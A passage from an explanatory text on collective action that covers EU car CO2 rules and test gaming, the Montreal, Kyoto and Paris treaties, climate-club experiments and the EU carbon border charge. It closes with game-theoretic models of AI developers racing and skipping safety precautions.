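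ACEA emphasised the continuity between the two periods. Autocar Pro's *Europe sees CO2 emissions from cars drop 34% in last 20 years* credits the fall to manufacturers' long-term efforts, "sustained both with and without legislation". Emissions fell in both periods, but the average annual fall grew from about 2.3 grams per kilometre between 1995 and 2007 to about 5 grams between 2007 and 2014.

### Other explanations for the faster decline

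The recession began in 2008, just as the EU was agreeing on the law. Some buyers switched to smaller cars, and several governments paid people to scrap old ones. In 2009 the average new car was 36 kilograms lighter than the year before and emitted 7.9 grams less. The Commission thought the recession and the scrappage schemes might explain some of that drop. But from 2009 to 2014 emissions fell by another 4.5 grams a year, although new cars had become heavier again. The European Environment Agency's *Monitoring CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2013) puts their average weight in 2012 at the highest in nine years. The recession can therefore explain part of the fall in 2009 but not the falls in later years.

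Diesel cars burn less fuel per kilometer than similar petrol cars, and many European governments taxed diesel more lightly. Between 2000 and 2007, diesel's share of new cars rose by 21 percentage points. The average diesel car in 2000 emitted 17 grams less carbon dioxide per kilometer than the average petrol car, so the switch would account for about 3.6 of the 13.5 grams by which emissions fell. This probably understates diesel's contribution, because diesel cars were also much heavier. The switch made the voluntary period look better, but it cannot explain why emissions fell faster afterward, since diesel's share was only three points higher in 2012 than in 2007.

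Fuel prices are harder to rule out. The price of oil roughly doubled between 2003 and 2007 while the decline in emissions slowed, which suggests that expensive fuel was not enough by itself. But oil was also expensive from 2011 to 2014, when emissions fell quickly, and much cheaper from 2015 to 2019, when they crept up. Buyers' concern about fuel costs may well have added to the effect of the law in those years, but it can't explain 2020, when oil was cheap and emissions fell by 14 grams.

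Lobbying affected how strict the law was. In the mid-1990s the EU had aimed for 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The law set a target of 130 grams and did not apply in full until 2015. The European Parliament said the gradual start was meant to give the industry time to adjust. In 2013 Germany, home to several makers of heavy cars, held up a deal on the 95-gram target, and the final version let each company leave out the highest-emitting 5% of its cars in 2020. The European Court of Auditors (2024), in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars*, estimated that this and other concessions may have saved manufacturers up to €13 billion in fines that year. They paid about €0.5 billion. With fewer concessions, they would presumably have sold cleaner cars rather than pay the larger fines. The law might have achieved more without such bargaining, but an industry this large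 will usually have some say in the rules that govern it.

The best evidence that the law had an effect is the timing of the emissions cuts. Laboratory emissions fell steeply when a new target took effect and stalled while companies waited for the next one. They barely changed in 2024, when almost every company already met its target, and fell by 10 grams in 2025, when a stricter target took effect. Subsidies for electric cars also helped, but subsidies and fuel prices would not naturally follow the law's timetable so closely. The pattern also shows a weakness of stepped targets, which give companies little reason to improve between steps.

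### Cleaner in the laboratory than on the road

All these averages come from a laboratory test, and a car usually burns more fuel on the road. According to the European Court of Auditors, emissions fell by 16% in the laboratory between 2009 and 2019, but by less than 7% on the road. The average gap between laboratory and road emissions grew from 17% in 2009 to about 38% in 2018.

A 17% gap means that the average new car in 2009 emitted about 170 grams per kilometre on the road. A drop of less than 7% over ten years is at most 1.2 grams a year, slower than the 1.9 grams a year recorded in the laboratory under the voluntary promise. The promise was also judged by laboratory results, so real emissions may have fallen by less than those results showed. Still, there is little sign that the law, in its first decade, cut emissions on the road more than the promise did.

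The test dated from the 1970s, and manufacturers learned to exploit its loopholes. For example, they could test a car without its heavier optional equipment and start with a fully charged battery. The Volkswagen brand sold about 1.6 million cars in the EU in 2009. If a company of that size were well above its target, each gram it cut from the test result would save it about €150 million a year in fines, even if drivers used no less fuel. Canada's regulators had also relied on a misleading measure of the northern cod, but here the companies being measured could manipulate the result.

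In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that could recognize an official test and turn the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. This fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and which the EU limits under a separate law. Much of the gaming of the CO2 test, by contrast, was legal. In both cases regulators judged a car by how it performed in a test that the manufacturer could predict in every detail.

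### A new test, fuel meters and electric cars

Work on a more realistic test had begun in 2007, and the scandal sped up its approval. Manufacturers have had to use it for new models since September 2017, and the EU has used its results to enforce the targets since 2021. The auditors cite estimates that the new test closed about half the gap. The EU also gave the Commission more power over the national authorities that approve new models and introduced checks on cars already on the road.

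Every new car since 2021 has also had to carry a meter that records how much fuel it uses. Early readings showed that petrol cars emitted about 24% more on the road than in the laboratory, and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or an engine, emitted 139 grams per kilometre on the road compared with 40 in the laboratory. The laboratory figure was based on the assumption that people would drive mostly on the battery. Many did not, especially employees with company cars, whose employers paid for the fuel. The EU changed the assumption, but only from 2025, so for several years car makers could use plug-in hybrids to meet their targets even though most of the savings credited to those cars did not occur on the road.

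National officials did not always check the new test thoroughly. They are supposed to attend at least one of each manufacturer's own tests every three years. In 2020 and 2021, German officials watched tests on 79 vehicles, Italian officials watched two and Dutch officials none, partly because of the pandemic. Officials found no problems in the 81 tests, but the auditors still concluded that the EU could not be sure manufacturers' declared emissions were correct.

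Emissions on the road did begin to fall steadily from 2020, mainly because the share of new cars that were fully electric rose from 2.2% in 2019 to 13.5% in 2022. Electric cars have no exhaust emissions for manufacturers to understate. Between 2010 and 2022, real emissions from new diesel cars stayed about the same, and those from new petrol cars fell by only 4.6%. Engines had become more efficient, but cars had also become heavier and more powerful. The law did little to discourage this because it gives makers of heavier cars a higher emissions target.

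### Softer targets for 2025 and 2035

*Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) replaced the original law, and lawmakers tightened it in 2023. Under the amended law, the average new car was to emit no more than 93.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre from 2025, 49.5 grams from 2030 and none from 2035.

In the first half of 2025, after manufacturers warned that they faced heavy fines, the EU relaxed the first of these targets by letting companies meet it on average over 2025 to 2027 instead of every year. Provisional figures from the European Environment Agency put the 2025 average at 96.7 grams, still 10 grams lower than in 2024. If the whole industry had been a single pool under the old rule, missing the target by 3.1 grams would have cost it about €3.2 billion in fines. The new rule postpones the obligation, so nobody owes anything yet, but if sales stay level, new cars will have to average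 about 92 grams in 2026 and 2027 to make up for 2025.

Many manufacturers, along with the German and Italian governments, argued that the 2035 target, a complete end to new cars with combustion engines, was too strict. In December 2025 the Commission proposed requiring a 90% cut in emissions from the 2021 level, instead of 100%. That would allow about 11 grams per kilometer, which manufacturers would have to offset with low-carbon steel or cleaner fuels. The change needs approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

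A legal target is firmer than ACEA's promise because somebody has to propose a change, defend it in public and win a vote. ACEA's members missed their target and paid nothing. But lawmakers are more likely to relax a legal target when many companies miss it together. Suzuki, one of a handful of companies that missed their targets in 2020, had to pay. In 2025, when much of the industry was at risk of missing, the EU changed the rule before any fines were due. A company that expects such a change has less reason to invest early. Companies that do invest early lose part of their reward, because rivals with more time to comply will pay them less to join a pool.

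## Treaties on the ozone layer and the climate

The European Union could fine Suzuki because Suzuki sells cars in Europe. No authority has similar power over national governments, so a treaty between them has to be self-enforcing. Countries have made several treaties to protect the atmosphere. The one on the ozone layer has almost ended production of the chemicals it first targeted. But global greenhouse gas emissions are still at about record levels, more than 30 years after countries first agreed to prevent dangerous climate change.

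### Why only three countries out of 100 might cut

The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that treaties without an outside enforcer may achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose each of 100 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 5 to itself, and each country's cut is worth 2 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone loses 3, so without a treaty no country cuts. If all 100 cut, each gains 100 × 2 − 5 = 195.

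The members of a treaty decide together whether to cut. With k members, each gets bk − c from cutting, so they cut only if k is at least c/b, which here is 2.5. A treaty therefore needs at least three members to achieve anything, and Schelling would have called those three a viable coalition.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (not worth cutting) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
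| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

A fourth member would do better to leave, because the other three would still find it worthwhile to cut and the country that left would get 6 instead of 3. But if one of three members leaves, the remaining two stop cutting, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 1. The treaty is therefore stable with three members and no more. Together the 100 countries gain 585, which is 3% of the 19,500 they could have gained.

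Adding countries to the world doesn't change the number of members, which depends only on c/b. If the cost rises from 5 to 199, c/b is 99.5 and all 100 countries join, because the treaty collapses if even one stays out. But each gains only 1. Barrett concluded that a treaty can keep nearly every country as a member only when there is little to gain from it.

Threats to punish free riders do not solve the problem. In theory, 99 countries could all stop cutting emissions forever if one country cheated, but each would have to give up 193 to punish a single offender. They would do better to carry on cutting, and the offender knows this. Respect for international law does not help much either, because it may make countries keep the treaties they have signed, but no law obliges them to sign.

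In the model, all countries are identical and purely selfish, and each either makes the full cut or does nothing. Real governments may be conditional cooperators, as many laboratory participants are. Nearly every country has joined the main climate treaties, which is consistent with the model because a country counts as a member there only if it does more than it would have done anyway.

### How the Montreal Protocol attracted everyone

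Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and all members of the United Nations later ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world was to do so by 2010.

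The main countries had little reason to free-ride. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that, even if no other country acted, the United States would spend about $21 billion controlling these chemicals and eventually gain more than $1.3 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. In the model's terms, b was larger than c. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did.

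A few large chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs, which meant governments had few producers to regulate. These companies were also in the best position to develop substitutes, so they could profit from the market that the Montreal Protocol created by phasing out CFCs.

Poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty and wanted cheap refrigerators. Factories might also have moved to countries outside the treaty. The negotiators dealt with this partly by banning members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers. The treaty also took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so no country had to risk acting almost alone.

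The trade ban was a credible threat because members had their own reason to impose it, which was that it would keep CFC production from moving abroad and undoing their efforts. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), members never had to impose the ban.

Developing countries also had more time to phase out CFCs, and from 1990 rich countries covered their extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, a small sum compared with the American estimate of the benefits. A much larger bill might have been harder to agree on.

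It is difficult to say how much of the treaty's success came from its design and how much from favorable circumstances. DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* describes the protocol in its subtitle as "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". The trade ban and the fund seem to have mattered most for poorer countries, since the richest ones had good reason to act anyway.

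#### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas once common in insulating foam. Old foam still leaks it, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly after production ended. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, although no government had reported new production.

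The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found foam makers in China that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how air moves to locate the source of the gas. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was about half of the global increase. The rest was hard to locate because many parts of the world had no monitoring stations nearby.

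China's government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. The case shows why it is useful to check compliance without relying on a country's own reports. But scientists took about six years to notice the problem and could not punish anyone. The treaty depended on China to enforce the ban on its own companies.

### Kyoto's binding targets and easy exit

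The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required 37 industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5% (Harstad 2023, *International Climate Action*). For most countries, cuts were measured by comparing average emissions in 2008–2012 with emissions in 1990. The targets were legally binding, but developing countries had none. Barrett collected the official figures for 2005, which exclude forests and other changes in land use.

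| Country | Kyoto target | Actual change by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6% | +25% |
| Japan | −6% | +7% |
| New Zealand | 0% | +25% |
| Russia | 0% | −29% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −15% |
| United States | −7% | +16% |

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, so its emissions target was not binding. Russia could meet its target without doing anything, because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. It could also sell its unused allowance to countries over their limits, which would help them comply without reducing emissions anywhere.

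Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target was supposed to cut an extra 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every tonne of excess emissions. But each country had to agree to its next target, so an offender could ask for one generous enough to cancel the penalty. It could also miss its target again, or leave the treaty, as Canada did in December 2012, a year after giving notice.

Trade agreements are easier to enforce than agreements to limit pollution because the injured country can retaliate. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that they broke its rules. The EU prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. A country can't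 retaliate against a polluter in the same way, because polluting more would harm everyone, including itself.

### Paris and the state of the pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly all countries. Each country chooses its own pledge and reports on its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the pledge. The shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and to limit it to 1.5°C if possible. In its 2026 *Emissions Gap Report*, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compared the pledges with the cuts needed to exceed 1.5°C by as little as possible. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the figures.

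| Change from 2025 emissions | Needed | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | −18% | −5% to −8% |
| By 2035 | −45% | −11% to −15% |

The world emitted the equivalent of about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024. The difference was too small for UNEP to tell whether emissions had stopped rising. UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and continue with similar efforts.

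The Paris Agreement may have achieved something despite these figures. When countries adopted it, UNEP expected warming of 3°C to 3.5°C under the policies of the time. But cheaper solar panels and batteries also explain part of the improvement since then, and nobody can observe how emissions would have changed without the agreement.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until November 4, 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and this time the withdrawal took only a year. In January 2026 he also ordered the country to leave the 1992 convention under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

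American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Higher demand for electricity and a return to coal were the main reasons. The gap between countries' pledges and their policies appeared to narrow, but mostly because UNEP no longer counted the American pledge.

### Experiments with thresholds and pledges

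Fear of a disaster might persuade countries to cooperate even without penalties. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each chip contributed paid every group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before contributing, students proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

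In some groups the students knew they needed exactly 150 chips, while in others they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. The loss was either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20. Ten groups played each of the four combinations.

| Average chips per group | Proposed | Pledged | Contributed | Disaster avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold, known loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
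| Known threshold, uncertain loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold, known loss | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold, uncertain loss | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, the students were playing an assurance game. If the other nine gave 135 chips, the last student could prevent a €15 loss by spending €6 on 15 chips. With an uncertain threshold, each chip between 100 and 200 reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 including the usual €0.05. Most of the necessary chips cost €1, and no selfish student would buy a chip at that price, although the ten students together would gain €2 from it. The game was therefore a prisoner's dilemma again.

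Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did little harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it ruined cooperation. This is discouraging for climate policy, because scientists can't say exactly how much warming would cause a disaster such as the collapse of an ice sheet. A smaller range of uncertainty might be less damaging. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* found that cooperation changed sharply around a particular level of uncertainty, as their theory predicted. A review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

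In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) then tested the system used in Paris. They put 195 students in groups of five, and each group could contribute up to 100 chips. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. Every chip beyond 50 cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points. Each group set a target, and its members made pledges and contributed in two stages.

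Some groups also had a review, in which members graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings. The review took place before the contributions, between the two stages or at the end, depending on the group.

Reviews made students set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on what they contributed. Groups that knew they would be graded at the end did best, contributing 19% more than groups without a review, which reduced the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%. Even this difference could have been due to chance, and the other two kinds of review had no clear effect on contributions.

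Free riders caused much of the shortfall. Of the 39 groups, the six that contributed 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.7 members who gave almost nothing in the first stage. The 11 groups that reached 75 chips had only one such member among them. Students who saw someone holding back gave less in the second stage. Real reviews may work even less well, because the students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, while countries express their pledges in different ways that are hard to compare. But public opinion at home may matter more to a government than a bad grade does to a student.

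### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015 to stop free riding. Its members would adopt a common carbon price, which makes polluters pay for each tonne they emit, and put a tariff on imports from non-members. The tariff would apply to all goods, however much pollution went into making them, because its purpose would be to make staying out expensive. Nordhaus calculated that even a small tariff could support a large club with substantial emissions cuts, while a club without penalties would achieve very little. But a higher carbon price would require a higher tariff, because it makes free riding more tempting.

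Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) point out in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that Nordhaus assumed outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs of their own, and they work out what happens if outsiders do retaliate. The table shows what one of the five players in their game earns, depending on how many of the other four join.

| Others who join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
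| Trade matters less: join | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Trade matters less: stay out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Trade matters more: join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade matters more: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

The club turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country gains by joining only if enough others join. All four others must join if trade matters less, but three are enough if it matters more.

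In their experiment, 20 groups of students played under each of four sets of conditions. In some groups, a single student could impose the link between trade and cooperation on everybody, but nobody had to join. When trade mattered less, all 20 of these groups tried the link, but fewer than half made it work. Other groups introduced the link only if enough members voted for it to make joining worthwhile, and those who voted for it had to join. Three-quarters of these groups tried the link and made it work.

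When trade mattered more, 19 of the 20 groups tried the link under either rule. The link worked in 15 groups where one student could impose it and in almost all the groups that needed a vote. These results favor a club that starts only once it has enough members, as the Montreal Protocol did. A single country that imposes tariffs and hopes others will follow runs a greater risk of a trade war.

### Europe's carbon border charge

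The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which took full effect on January 1, 2026, is the closest existing thing to a climate club. It covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. European makers of these goods need permits for their carbon emissions, and importers now have to buy certificates at a matching price. Importers owe less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home (Mondaq, *The World's First Carbon Border-adjusted Tax Enters Its Definitive Phase*, 2026).

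Suppose, for example, that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that the European price is €80 per tonne. The full charge on that steel would be €160. If the exporting country had already charged €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer would owe only €100. (In practice the charge starts much lower, because the EU still gives its own producers many free permits, which it is phasing out.)

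This measure is milder than Nordhaus's tariff. It removes the advantage a foreign steelmaker gets from weak climate rules, but only on steel sold in Europe. Barrett pointed out in 2008 that such charges stop production from moving abroad but leave most of the free-riding problem in place. A country can still burn coal to make steel for its own builders or for buyers outside the EU without paying the EU anything.

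Customs officers were able to run the EU's carbon border system from the start. The EU recorded about 1.66 million tonnes of covered imports in the first six days, 98% of them iron and steel, according to The Brussels Times' *Tougher EU customs checks as carbon border rules enforce 50-tonne limits* (2026). But importers don't have to pay for 2026 imports until 2027, so it is too early to measure the effect on emissions.

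Some governments have already responded to the European charge. China has extended its carbon pricing, Turkey has launched a trading scheme after years of preparation, and Japan has cited the charge in support of its own policies, according to Modern Ghana's *EU carbon border tax redraws rules for trade in carbon-heavy goods*. If a government's exporters have to pay for carbon anyway, it would rather collect the money itself. But these countries had other reasons to price carbon, and Turkey was preparing its scheme before the charge took full effect. The charge also covers few products, which limits what it can achieve. On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

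#### Retaliation and fairness

The United States, China and India have complained that the charge raises their exporters' costs and is likely to cause trade disputes. Defenders reply that foreign producers pay only what European ones pay. This makes retaliation harder to justify than it would be against a tariff on all goods, but countries may still retaliate. Calculating the emissions behind each product is also difficult, and the default figures for importers without good records can be very high.

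Barrett's deeper objection to trade penalties in general is that somebody has to decide what each country must do. If a few rich countries set the terms, others may see the penalties as illegitimate and start a trade war. Negotiating the rules with the affected countries would help, but would take longer and might produce weaker rules.

India and South Africa have repeatedly criticized the EU for acting alone, and the dispute resurfaced at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Many developing countries consider it unfair to impose a European carbon price on poorer economies that are still industrializing. The burden can be heavy for small firms. Das reported in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (October 2026) that small Indian steel exporters faced new compliance costs and weaker demand from Europe.

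Some poorer countries could gain from the EU's carbon charge on imports. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) suggests that places with cheap renewable electricity could attract industries that want to sell low-carbon goods to Europe. But it adds that this depends on affordable capital and capable institutions, which many of these countries lack. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the same difficulty by combining its trade ban with a fund for poorer countries. The European charge has no comparable fund, and a climate fund would have to be far larger, because replacing coal plants and steelworks costs much more than replacing the chemicals in refrigerators.

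## Models of a race between AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI may be competing for a prize, such as a huge market, that goes mostly to whoever gets there first. Each then has a reason to save time by skipping precautions, even if haste makes an accident that could ruin them all more likely. By contrast, a country that refuses to cut its emissions saves money but doesn't win anything by polluting first. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that the worst risks of advanced AI, unlike those of climate change, may fall first on its own developers and users, which gives a developer some reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

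### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which a disaster would destroy. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2%, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time, but the risk rises to 20%. If both hurry, their chances are even again and the risk is 30%. The last two rows of the table show the same race when the risk is 50% if either or both developers hurry.

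| Payoff to one developer | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk: be careful | 49 | 16 |
| Lower risk: hurry | 64 | 35 |
| Higher risk: be careful | 49 | 10 |
| Higher risk: hurry | 40 | 25 |

At the lower risk, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Hurrying gains a developer 15 if its rival is careful and 19 if its rival hurries, so both hurry and each gets 35 instead of the 49 it would get if both were careful. An authority could solve the problem by fining developers that hurry. Once the expected fine reaches 19, being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does. An expected fine between 15 and 19 turns the race into an assurance game.

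At the higher risk, the race is an assurance game even without a fine. A developer that hurries while its rival is careful gets 40, less than the 49 it would get by being careful too, so credible evidence that the rival will be careful is enough to make care the better choice. Without such evidence, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to be careful.

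Greater danger can thus make a voluntary agreement easier to keep, but only if the developers know about the danger. A developer that wrongly believes its own hurrying carries a 20% risk still expects a payoff of 64 from hurrying. Research that corrected this belief could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

The table includes only the developers. Two careful developers still run a 2% risk of disaster, which may be acceptable to them but not to the public.

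### More rivals and better-informed rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

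In the first case, no team knows even its own capability, so all choose the same s. If one team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by lowering s. A larger µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

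The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. The table gives the risks calculated from them for e = 1 and µ = 2. When µ = 2, the range of capabilities is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

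When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows, with its safety level s equal to its lead divided by e. The average lead here is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

There are exceptions. When µ and e are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When µ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

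The finding about knowledge need not contradict the evidence from villages, where people cooperated because they could see what others did. Valencia's farmers watched whether their neighbors kept the rules, while the teams in this model learn who is ahead. Inspections that show how careful each developer is could make a race safer, but test scores that show a rival close behind could make it more dangerous. It may be hard to reveal how careful a developer is without also revealing its progress, since an inspector who tests a system for dangerous abilities learns how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs. They suggest merging teams or starting joint projects, which would reduce the number of rivals and the enmity between them.

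### Five factors that help developers cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by researchers at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. The right-hand column shows where each appears in the lower-risk race above.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A developer thinks its rival will probably be careful | Probability p |
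| Shared upside | Both do well if both are careful | 49 |
| Low exposure | A careful developer loses little if its rival hurries | 16 |
| Low advantage | A developer gains little by hurrying past a careful rival | 64 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both hurry | 35 |

Because this race is a prisoner's dilemma, trust can't help unless the payoffs change. An expected fine of 17 lowers both payoffs from carelessness, 64 and 35, and being careful is then the better choice if p, the probability that the other developer is careful, is above one half. Building trust and imposing penalties can therefore work together, and a penalty too small to make developers careful on its own may still be worth having.

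Askell and colleagues used this reasoning to ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and customers already make an unsafe drug costly for its maker. In 2019 they thought the same forces were weaker for AI. Buyers could not easily judge how safe a system was, much of the harm might fall on other people, and a company could not pay for a catastrophe that cost more than it owned. Regulators also lacked information, and companies could move to another country.

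If developers compete indefinitely to stay ahead, the race resembles a repeated game. But one sudden advance might put a company years ahead of the others, which would make the race more like a single round.

Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs about AI, sharing safety research, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet high standards. They admitted that it was too simple to treat companies as either cooperating or not. A company may neglect safety without meaning to, or its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word.

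### When penalizing haste does harm

Fining developers for haste helps only if haste is a problem. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. A careful developer pays for precautions and advances one step per round. A hasty one pays nothing and advances v steps per round, but has a probability d of losing everything it has earned. The table gives the results for a short race with a large prize when v = 1.5.

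| Disaster risk from haste | What spreads | What earns developers more overall |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Haste | Haste |
| 33% to 78% | Haste | Care |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

The boundaries are risks of 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). Two hasty developers finish v times as fast as two careful ones, so they earn v times as much per round if nothing goes wrong. If d is the risk that something does go wrong, they do better than two careful developers when v(1 − d) is greater than 1, which here means a risk below 33%. Between the two boundaries, developers would earn more if all were careful, but a hasty developer beats a careful one so often that haste spreads. Only this middle range is a collective-action problem that calls for a rule against haste. It widens when more than two developers race, because a larger group is more likely to include one that hurries and wins.

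Being careful until a rival hurries often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it does not help in a short race, because the rival wins before the response can hurt it. Taking away a hasty developer's income for one round does not help either, because the final prize is much larger. Monitoring matters much more in a long race, where most of the money comes from products sold along the way.

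In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) then let careful developers slow down hasty ones, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them, though doing so also slowed the careful developers. This reduced haste in the middle range. But when punishers lost little speed and slowed their targets a lot, it also suppressed haste at risks below 33%, where haste earned more. Rewards that helped careful rivals go faster did not have this drawback, but in the middle range they usually reduced haste less. A careful developer that gives no rewards always does better than one that does, so developers have an incentive to free-ride on others' rewards. Han and colleagues recommended rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong penalties when the risk is clearly high,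 as with new aircraft.

The case against blanket penalties depends on counting only the developers' earnings. In the model, a 30% risk of disaster is worth taking because the prize arrives sooner and nobody outside the race gets hurt. If a disaster also did the public harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, haste would be worthwhile only when the risk was below about 3%, instead of 33%. For technologies that can do this much damage to outsiders, a rule against all haste would rarely suppress anything useful.

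### Penalties only for those who sign

A regulator may not know how risky a technology is until people have used it widely. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers decide whether to be bound by a safety rule. Before the race, each of two developers can offer to sign an agreement to be careful, which takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then hurries is slowed down as a penalty. A developer that refuses to sign can hurry without penalty, but a rival that was willing to sign will then usually hurry too.

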